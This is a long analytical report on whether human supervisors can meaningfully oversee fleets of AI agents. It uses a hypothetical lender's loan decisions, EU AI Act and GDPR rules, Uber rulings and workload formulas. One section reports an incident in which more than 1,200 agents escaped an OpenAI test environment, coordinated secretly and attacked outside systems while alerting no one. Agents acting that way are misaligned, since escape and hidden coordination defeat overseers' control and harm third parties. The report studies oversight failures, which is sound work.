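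| Action | Tier | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering documents | On the loop | A mistaken request is usually easy to correct |
| Refusing a loan | In the loop, before the applicant hears | A later reversal may come after she has lost the house |
| Paying out a large loan | In the loop | The lender may not get the money back, and the borrower may be unable to repay it |
| Changing a scoring rule | In command | One change affects every later file |

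The first row needs an exception. If an agent sends an applicant's bank statements to the wrong person, nobody can take them back, so the lender should restrict where agents can send documents.

The actions in the table also affect one another. An agent that fails to collect a second payslip may cause a refusal several steps later, and the supervisor who reviews the refusal will miss the error if she sees only the calculated score. She needs to see which documents the agent relied on and which it never obtained, so approving a refusal takes more work than the table suggests.

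Changing a scoring rule is a different kind of decision from approving a file. If an agent's proposal for a new rule appears in the supervisor's queue between two refusals, she may approve it with the same click. The proposal should go to someone with authority over lending policy, with results showing how past applicants would have fared under the new rule.

A mixed design reduces the number of approvals but may not reduce it enough. Even if the agents refuse only one applicant in ten, the supervisor would have 48 refusals to read every hour. The lender would then need more reviewers or fewer agents. Reclassifying refusals as minor would lower the number of required approvals without making the refusals any less serious for applicants.

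Shah, a consultant, told the London conference that for the next six to 12 months, most live uses would still have a person approving consequential actions or taking part in the decision. Over 24 to 36 months, he expects more repeatable work to move to supervision, at a speed that depends on the risk. His forecast is not based on any measurement of how well people supervise.

### Which tiers could satisfy Article 14

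Article 14 does not mention any of the three tiers, so using one of them does not automatically satisfy it. AESIA's non-binding guide calls for a human in command of every system and usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even at high volume. In its example of a system that proposes amounts of public aid, an official validates the amount for each family. The guide does not particularly recommend having people only on the loop in high-risk cases, because harm to someone's fundamental rights may be difficult to reverse.

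This advice suits refusals well, but it is too strict as a rule for everything a high-risk fleet does. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, and requesting a payslip is less risky than refusing a mortgage. AESIA also acknowledges that approving every action is often impossible when there are very many. If a lender insisted on it anyway, its supervisors would probably approve actions without thinking about them.

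An in-the-loop arrangement could meet the duty if the approvals are more than nominal and the lender does not penalise the supervisor for the delay when she withholds one. An on-the-loop arrangement could meet it for actions that somebody can still stop or fully reverse when the alarm sounds, provided the alarms detect the errors that matter and somebody is on duty to answer them. If nobody answers, the agents should pause. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, calls oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so a veto that nobody ever has time to use would not be effective oversight.

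Being in command is necessary but unlikely to be enough for a high-risk fleet. Johann Laux, on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast (2026), describes human oversight, much as Article 14 does, as something that happens while a system is in use. A board that approves the fleet once and reads an annual report cannot override a refusal on the day it is issued.

A supervisor in command can still catch errors that show only across many cases, such as the vending-machine agent's losses. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. They also stress that different people can share these tasks. The lender could give the refusals to credit officers, the alarms to the fleet supervisor and the monthly figures to the head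 of credit, which would be more realistic than expecting one employee to handle all three.

### Whether "on the loop" is a new name for losing control

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that moving a person from in the loop to on the loop gives up human control while still claiming to keep it. Human Rights Watch counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the weapon effectively operates without a human. The Pentagon's own definition gives the critics some support, because a weapon with a human veto can still count as autonomous. The definition covers weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves once activated, and the 2023 wording, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes those whose operators can override them.

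Defenders can reply that approving each action was never the only form of control. Under U.S. Department of Defense policy, the test is whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's 2012 directive also allowed operator-supervised weapons only to defend bases and vehicles with people in them against attacks that were too fast or too numerous, and barred them from selecting human targets. People no longer controlled each shot, but they still decided where the weapon could be used and against what. The same argument applies in offices, where a supervisor who has 30 good alarms a day and time to investigate them may prevent more harm than one who approves thousands of files unread.

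The reply is convincing only where firm limits and a real chance to intervene replace the approvals. They can do so for the lender's document requests, but the critics are right about refusals, which are hard to undo. A lender that moves an action to on the loop after finding that its staff catch and correct nearly all the errors in time has changed the form of its control, while one that does so because the approval queue has grown too long has given up control without replacing it.

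## How attention per decision falls as agents are added

The lender could tell its supervisor to read every refusal, or even every file, but it would still need enough staff time to do so. The number of people needed for a given amount of review is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

### The workload formula

The number of reviews that reach people each hour equals the number of agents, times the actions each agent completes in an hour, times the share of those actions that goes to a person. Multiplying by the minutes one review takes gives the review time the fleet demands. A supervisor can supply only part of each hour, because she also takes breaks, answers messages and writes up cases. Dividing the time demanded by the time one person can supply gives the staff required:

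supervisors needed = agents × actions per hour × share escalated × minutes per review ÷ usable minutes per hour

At the lender, each finished file counts as one action. Assume that a review takes three minutes, which is fast for checking the reasons and documents behind a loan decision, and that a supervisor has 50 usable minutes per hour. If a person reviews every file, the lender needs 40 × 12 × 1 × 3 ÷ 50 = 28.8, or 29 supervisors. If a person reviews one file in ten, it needs 2.88, or three.

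The lender has one reviewer. In 50 minutes she can properly review about 17 of the 480 files, or 3.5%. If she opens all of them, she has about six seconds for each, which is perhaps enough to read the applicant's name and the outcome. The figures for other numbers of agents would be as follows.

| Agents | Files per hour | Seconds per file if she opens them all | Share she can review properly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
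| 1 | 12 | 250 | All |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | 28% |
| 10 | 120 | 25 | 14% |
| 40 | 480 | 6 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 1,200 | 2.5 | 1.4% |

With one agent, she has time to spare. With two, the 24 files need 72 minutes, which is more than she has. Her time per file drops by 225 seconds as she goes from one agent to ten, but by only about 22 more from ten to 100, because so little is left by then.

### What the formula leaves out

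The formula uses hourly averages, but files don't arrive evenly. Three supervisors can review 50 files an hour, and a 10% escalation share sends them 48, leaving room for two more each hour. If an employer changes the layout of its payslips and the agents escalate 20 extra files one morning, the backlog takes ten hours to clear. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a hypothetical headquarters. The system's output determines how many items each officer has to monitor, regardless of how many the staff can manage, and officers have the least time to intervene when events move fastest.

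Switching between files also takes time. Richard and colleagues cite human-factors research showing that people who only monitor a system detect failures later and need time to work out what it has been doing before they can step in. In studies of remote supervision, the time available is consistently one of the best predictors of how well people take over, often more important than experience. If rebuilding the context adds one minute to each review, the lender's supervisor gets through about 12 files an hour instead of 17, and handling a 10% escalation share takes four people instead of three.

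In the formula, every file is also a separate risk, but agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Those were different models, and 40 copies of one model would presumably agree more often. If the lender's agents misread overseas payslips, they could do so in every such file all day without escalating any of them. Shared errors can also help the supervisor, because one bad file can lead her to all the others, so a well-chosen sample can uncover more errors than its size suggests.

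Finally, three minutes of review may not find an error, so even 29 reviewers could miss many of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their work but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

### Oversight saturation

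Reid and colleagues call it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster and in greater volume than their human overseers can keep up with. Automation bias and approval fatigue both contribute to it. Some reviewers disengage altogether, and over time they may lose the skills needed to judge the work. All this can happen long before a failure gets past them.

The formula helps explain why saturation is so hard to see. Managers have usually fixed the number of agents and supervisors, and the firm wants its files closed, but nobody has fixed the minutes per review. When a fleet needs more review time than the staff can supply, each review therefore gets shorter. At six seconds per file, one supervisor can "review" all 480 files in her 50 minutes, so the two sides of the equation balance again and her manager sees an empty queue.

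Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time. If the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers, so that the minutes per review don't fall. But slowing or pausing agents reduces the firm's output at the busiest times, when managers will be most tempted to raise the maximum.

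Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way developers build agents makes the problem worse. Developers largely measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as separate from the system's quality. By those measures, an agent that closes 24 files an hour is better than one that closes 12 equally well, even though it halves the supervisor's time for each file. The supervisor can approve a decision with one click, but to do so responsibly she must judge the case as an expert would, consider what could go wrong, and keep track of the agent's plan and earlier actions. Mitchell and colleagues say that current interfaces do not support this work, and they want developers to give the supervisor's needs as much weight as the agent's capability.

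They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers use people's approvals to train agents, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will favour confident, simplified summaries. That would make later reviewers even less likely to notice a problem.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would only partly solve these problems, because users rarely study explanations in detail, explanations can increase unwarranted trust, and no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session. The remedies they propose take time. Compulsory breaks reduce the usable minutes in each hour, and each review takes longer if the reviewer must record her own view before seeing the agent's. With 40 usable minutes an hour and four minutes per review, the lender's supervisor could review ten files an hour, which is probably a more realistic rate for careful work than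 17.

This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. It makes a good case that heavy use of AI can weaken oversight, but it does not show how much or how quickly this happens to someone supervising many agents.

### What people do when agents ask for approval

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on approvals, for its coding agent Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). High acceptance rates alone prove little about attention, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.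 They may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

Many users avoid some or all permission requests. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

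Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The rise in interruptions doesn't show that users caught more harmful actions, because the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

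Anthropic has also tested whether people catch such actions. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

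Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it stood to benefit if people did badly. The testers were working in an artificial environment with no project of their own to protect, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated. Those who had clicked through 50 requests may also have been more careless to begin with. These problems probably don't fully explain such a low catch rate, and the decline is what one would expect from saturation. The lender's supervisor would pass her fiftieth file in under seven minutes if she opened all 480 each hour. However, the testers were reviewing shell commands rather than credit files, and nobody has run the same test on loan officers.

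### Whether more agents per person means more missed errors

The Anthropic study shows what happens as requests accumulate, not as agents are added. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, says that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions run for hours or many run in parallel, but it does not measure how oversight changes with each additional agent. No published experiment appears to assign people different numbers of AI agents and count the errors they miss. How many agents one person can supervise is still an open question, as it was in *Symbiotic AI* (2025).

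The closest evidence comes from a user study in *ParallelPilot* (2026), which tested an interface for running several coding agents at once. With the new interface, participants completed more work in less time and ran an average of 3.25 agents in parallel, about one more than with the ordinary interface. They also expected to be comfortable supervising 1.44 more agents in future. However, their ratings of how much control they had and how well they could redirect an agent did not rise significantly. Participants chose how many agents to run, so the study shows that a better interface can lead people to take on more agents, but it does not show how many they can supervise safely.

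People have supervised groups of drones and robots for longer than groups of AI agents, so there is more evidence on them. Richard and colleagues cite several studies in which oversight got worse when one operator had to monitor multiple agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or in cluttered conditions. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators' own estimates of how many drones they could manage averaged 7.54 with advisory software and 6.83 without it. *GURU* (2026) reports field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

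These numbers can't be applied directly to the lender. Robots in a team usually serve one mission, so their operator can direct them as a group, whereas each loan file concerns a different person with different documents. On the other hand, a loan application can safely wait ten minutes, while an unattended robot might crash. The research is still a reason to doubt a supervisor who says she is coping, because people can keep a large group running while overloaded.

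### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, more than 1,200 agents broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although they should have had no contact with one another. *When AI Runs Itself* (2026), an article by the law firm Katten, says that no agent alerted a researcher and that OpenAI detected the activity only after a target had begun tracking the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its agents had probably been responsible.

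An alarm on the first message would have been enough, because the agents should have had no contact. Reading all the messages would have taken one person more than 190 hours, at ten seconds each. The incident also isn't evidence about tired reviewers, because the agents were in a test, not an approval queue.

The agents escalated nothing, so the workload formula, which depends on the share of cases escalated, gives a staffing requirement of zero. A firm that plans its staffing from the cases its agents choose to escalate could therefore have the fewest supervisors when it has the most serious problem.

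### When a low review share is enough

There is a good argument that these figures don't prove oversight is weak. Most of what agents do is trivial or easy to undo, and a supervisor who reads 3.5% of files may be reading the ones that matter most. In a sample of nearly a million actions that agents took through its public interface, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. Claude Code's automatic mode applies this reasoning. It lets the agent read files without any check, and edit files inside the user's project because the user can review those edits later. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the 97% approval rate gives its argument some support.

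Reid and colleagues, who do not sell such a product, also think automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions. They would keep human review for actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, that reach outside the organisation, or that the agent has low confidence in.

The argument is right about document requests and most other routine steps, but the 0.8% figure offers only limited reassurance. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, nearly half of them were in software engineering, and the figure counts single actions, while an agent may take dozens for one loan application. If each of the lender's files involved 20 actions, the fleet would take 9,600 actions an hour, and 0.8% of those would be about 77. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take five people.

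An action is also reversible only while somebody might still notice that it was wrong. The lender can correct a mistaken income figure at any time before the decision, but if nobody looks at the figure, it becomes part of a refusal. Oversight therefore depends on how much proper attention the consequential decisions get, including those the agents did not flag. If one file in ten is a refusal, the lender's supervisor can read only about a third of the refusals properly, even if she reads nothing else. She could supervise at most 13 agents if she had to read every refusal herself, with no allowance for busy hours.

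## Whether a recorded approval satisfies the duty

No court can have ruled yet on whether a recorded approval satisfies Article 14, because the article does not apply to any high-risk system before December 2027. A similar question already arises under data protection law, which treats decisions made by a machine alone differently from those in which a person took part. Disputes under that law have depended on whether employees who were supposed to check a machine's decisions actually did.

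### The test in data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying on automated processing alone for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application, so the article already matters to the lender.

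Whether a recorded approval satisfies the article depends mostly on how the word "solely" is read. A literal reading would let a firm escape the article by having an employee click on each decision. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in 2017 guidelines, which Rijo reports call for meaningful involvement and "not a token review". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, set out the test in more detail in 2019. Under that test, reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They have to weigh and interpret it, and they need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

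In a 2025 draft, the Dutch regulator added that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Its final guidance, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not take in. A credit officer who only checks whether an agent added up the applicant's income correctly would not meet that requirement.

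Under Article 22, a decision with only token human approval counts as solely automated. The token approval is not itself an offence, but the decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

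These rules may become looser. PPC Land reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a firm would be allowed to fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it decided nothing, since its business customers made the decisions about contracts.

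The Court rejected this argument. According to the German court that had referred the case, a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", and producing it was already an automated decision. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency would owe people no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

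A firm thus cannot avoid Article 22 just because somebody else formally decides at a later stage. But the judgment doesn't describe what any bank employee did with OQ's application, so it isn't a ruling on careless reviewers. An article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result rested on a factual finding about how closely banks followed the scores.

The lender operates the agents and employs the supervisor, so the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise, and the lender can find the reasons for a refusal if it keeps proper records. The point about the determining role applies more easily. If the supervisor confirms almost every refusal that the agents propose, an applicant could argue that the agents have decided and she has only passed the decision on. The lender would answer that she agrees because their proposals are right. SCHUFA doesn't settle which argument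 should win.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closer to addressing this question in April 2023, in three linked judgments on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. Some of the Uber drivers had lost their accounts after the company's software flagged possible fraud. Uber said these decisions were not fully automated, because one or more people on its Risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each flagged case.

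The court did not accept this. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, an English summary of the judgment, says Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures on what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block. According to Fountain Court Chambers, the lower court had accepted the human review, and the court overturned it on this point.

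Uber lost because the GDPR makes a firm responsible for demonstrating that it complies, and a general statement that somebody looked at every case was not enough. The court did not find that the people in Kraków were lazy or badly trained, and as far as the summary shows, they may have worked hard. A lender that could produce only a list of approvals and the approver's name would be in much the same position.

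According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that Uber had wrongly rejected three of the four drivers' requests for information about the decisions, while the fourth driver had not shown enough. Uber had to explain which factors had counted and how much weight they carried. In October 2023 a district court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers. The drivers' union, ADCU, put the penalties at €584,000 in its statement *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

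A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. This was legally an easier case. CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint, reports in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber is contesting the fine. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that its policies include human review, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

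The deputy chair of the Dutch authority said a human being should have looked at these decisions first. The 2023 judgment suggests that a company would not protect itself by taking her words literally and hiring people to look at decisions very quickly.

Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive requires digital work platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and it protects staff who override those systems. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive doesn't cover loan applicants, and a lender's lawyer could use it against them by arguing that the EU would have required enough staff in the AI Act if it had meant to. The better reply is that the "necessary support" required by Article 26 of the AI Act already implies enough reviewers.

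### The British test

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

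The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it sets a different test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The lender's supervisor has a button for rejecting each decision, so her six-second review would take a decision outside that definition. Parliament put both tests in the same section of the Act, so it presumably meant "meaningful involvement" to require more than having the button.

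Whether a recorded approval satisfies the duty matters less in Britain than in the EU. A British lender may now make significant decisions by machine alone, provided it tells people about them, lets them make representations and contest the result, and gives them access to human intervention. A firm therefore has less reason to pretend that somebody reviewed a refusal. Tighter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data. The minister can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could lower the standard with Parliament's approval but without a new Act.

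The regulator's interpretation, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is still a draft, updated on 31 March 2026. It is also meant to inform a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. The code is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the draft says reviewers should have the training to understand a system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. It also reports that, under the draft, designing a system is not in itself meaningful involvement, because the design comes before any real decision. By the same reasoning, the lender's head of credit could not count as the human involved in a refusal just because she had written the lending policy.

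The ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents on 8 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), it already expects firms to set approval thresholds in proportion to the risk of what an agent can do with personal data. The ICO mentions human approval of high-risk actions as one emerging approach, and suggests registering each agent to an owner. If the lender registered the same employee as owner of all 40 agents, an inspector would know whom to call, but the employee would have no more time to oversee them.

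### Five conditions for a real approval

Regulators and courts describe meaningful involvement in different words, but they mostly require the reviewer to have time, information, competence and the power to refuse. The Uber judgment shows that the firm also needs evidence of this, and the strongest evidence is a record of the cases in which the reviewer disagreed. The lender's supervisor meets only some of these conditions.

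The supervisor's biggest problem is lack of time. European guidance quoted by the ICO calls for a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data" when somebody contests an automated decision. She has about six seconds per file, which is far too little for such an assessment, and she could not read all the refusals properly even if she read nothing else.

She also lacks information, because her screen shows only a list of outcomes. Adding the agent's reasons would help, but an agent that has misread a payslip will give reasons that fit the misreading. She needs the payslip itself, and she may also need information that was never in the file, such as the applicant's explanation for three missed payments. A review limited to what the agent has already considered will tend to repeat its conclusion.

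Her competence is less of a concern because she is an experienced credit officer, but she still has to know where these particular agents go wrong. A reviewer who knows that the agents struggle with overseas payslips can find an error in a minute that a better credit officer without this knowledge might miss.

On paper, she also has full power to overrule the agents, but whether she can use it depends on her employer. The ICO said in 2019 that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Dan Leiva, an adviser to companies on AI, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that nobody will stop a system if they are penalised for it. She can be penalised without being reprimanded. If the lender judges her by the number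 of files she clears, she will soon notice that spending three minutes on one doubtful refusal counts against her, because she could have cleared nearly 30 files in that time.

The last condition concerns the lender's records, which show that she approved a file and when. On a European Commission forum, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026) asks whether a firm could show six months later what a reviewer saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation, and whether she could still have intervened. Another participant, Royce Priem, replied that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so a firm that fails to capture them then cannot reconstruct them. A lender with such records could have answered the question that Uber could not. However, Phiri promotes a framework for keeping them, and neither participant cites a ruling that requires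 them.

The supervisor's sign-offs would probably not count as meaningful involvement because, although she is qualified and has formal authority, she has no time to read the files. Adding reviewers with access to the underlying documents would fix most of this problem. The lender would also have to record each case in which a reviewer changed an outcome or asked for more evidence, and the reason.

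### When few refusals mean a good system

A record of refusals can mislead in the other direction. The lender's reviewers may almost never overrule an agent because the agents are almost never wrong. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives the example of a system that is right 99.7% of the time. If the lender's agents were that accurate and refused one applicant in ten, or 48 an hour, they would wrongly refuse about one applicant every seven hours, so a perfectly attentive reviewer might overrule them only once a day.

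The share of refusals that reviewers overturn depends on two things, namely how often the agents are wrong and how many of those errors the reviewers catch. If reviewers never overturn a correct refusal, then

override rate = agents' error rate × share of errors caught

A low rate can come from either factor, as in these three invented cases.

| Per 1,000 proposed refusals | Wrong refusals | Caught by reviewers | Override rate | Wrong refusals sent out |
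| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor agents, careful reviewers | 20 | 15 | 1.5% | 5 |
| Poor agents, nominal review | 20 | 1 | 0.1% | 19 |
| Very good agents, careful reviewers | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0 |

An inspector would see the same override rate at the second and third lenders, although one wrongly refuses 19 applicants and the other wrongly refuses none. Setting a minimum override rate by law would therefore be a mistake. Reviewers would meet it by overturning sound decisions, and firms would have a reason to keep poor agents.

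The ICO's position in 2019 was compatible with the lender's defence. The ICO wanted firms to flag cases where reviewers both routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Only then might the decisions count as solely automated. A lender whose reviewers routinely agree may therefore still defend itself with evidence that they genuinely assessed the output.

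The lender needs evidence other than the override rate that its reviewers are assessing the files. It could have a second credit officer read a random sample of confirmed refusals without seeing the first verdict. It could also place known mistakes in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Ordinary work records help too. A reviewer who rarely overturns a decision but often opens the bank statements, telephones applicants and sends files back for a missing document is clearly doing more than clicking to confirm. Without any such evidence, the lender is asking a court to assume that its agents make good decisions, which is what the review was meant to check.

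### What a six-second approval still does

A quick sign-off has some use. It creates a dated record with a name on it, which gives refused applicants someone to contact and auditors someone to question. It also creates a short delay before the agent's proposal takes effect. A supervisor who sees 30 refusals in a row from one agent might stop it before the next one, even if she has read none of the files.

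An approval given in seconds can do almost nothing to correct an error in a single file, which is why refusals require approval. It can also leave the applicant worse off than if nobody had approved anything. The GDPR gives people the right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision, and the right to obtain human intervention, when the decision is solely automated. A lender that says "our credit officer decided" is in effect telling the applicant that she has neither right. If the credit officer spent six seconds on the file, the applicant loses the protection meant for automated decisions without getting a human decision.

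It might be more honest for the lender to admit that the agents make the decisions, rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22, and have its reviewer handle the refusals that applicants contest. The ICO noted in 2019 that human intervention in automated decisions is needed only case by case. If one refused applicant in ten asked for a review, the reviewer would get about five cases an hour and could spend ten minutes on each, which is enough for a proper review. But the lender would have to justify the exception, and it would be harder to argue that automation is necessary for the contract if a competitor still had people read its refusals.

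This arrangement also helps only the people who ask. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. Applicants who assume the bank must be right will not complain, and the people affected when an agent misreads overseas payslips may well be new to the country and its rules.

### How far the answer carries over to Article 14

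Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person took part in a particular decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can effectively oversee a system. Regulators already read the two together. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, draws on Article 14 to explain what human intervention under the GDPR should achieve. Courts may well use Article 22 to interpret Article 14 when the first cases under Article 14 arrive, because both provisions exist to protect people from the effects of automated decisions.

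Article 14 governs the provider's design, so software that lets a supervisor open every document and reverse every outcome may satisfy it even if she never does either. The provider's compliance doesn't help the lender, which has to support her in using those functions. The lender's logs would show that she spent about six seconds on each file.

A fleet can comply with Article 14 even if individual approvals are nominal. If good alarms, firm limits and careful reading of a well-chosen sample provide the actual oversight, the lender could drop the six-second approvals without weakening it. But a lender whose only evidence of oversight is a list of such approvals has very little to show a regulator.

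## Who is blamed when a fleet fails

A regulator reading a log of six-second approvals can immediately see who gave them, but can learn little about oversight. If the lender's agents wrongly refuse hundreds of applicants, people looking for someone to blame will probably start with the person named in the log.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

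One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water in part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position. Faced with many alarms at once, the operators concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

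The operators made the accident worse, but they had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the same pipe. Two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. By then the plane was at such a steep angle that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back each time a pilot lowered the nose, which the crew had to do to recover. Neither pilot could feel through the controls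 that the other was steering the opposite way. French investigators described failures of design and training as well as errors by the crew, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus over the 2009 crash in 2023. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The companies had blamed pilot error, but the presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Airbus had known of problems with this type of sensor since at least 2002, according to an investigation cited in AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, and both said they would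 appeal. A court can therefore hold companies responsible rather than the nearest operator, but this conviction came almost 17 years after the crash.

Human operators are not always blamed for accidents. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing, and that the accidents became public only after a months-long inquiry had traced the fault. The lender's supervisor is more exposed to blame than those technicians were. Her screen lists every refusal and she has a stop button, so afterwards it will look as though she could have known.

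Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, and she writes about public perception, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. But she suspects that perceptions of fault enter official reports and eventually the law.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

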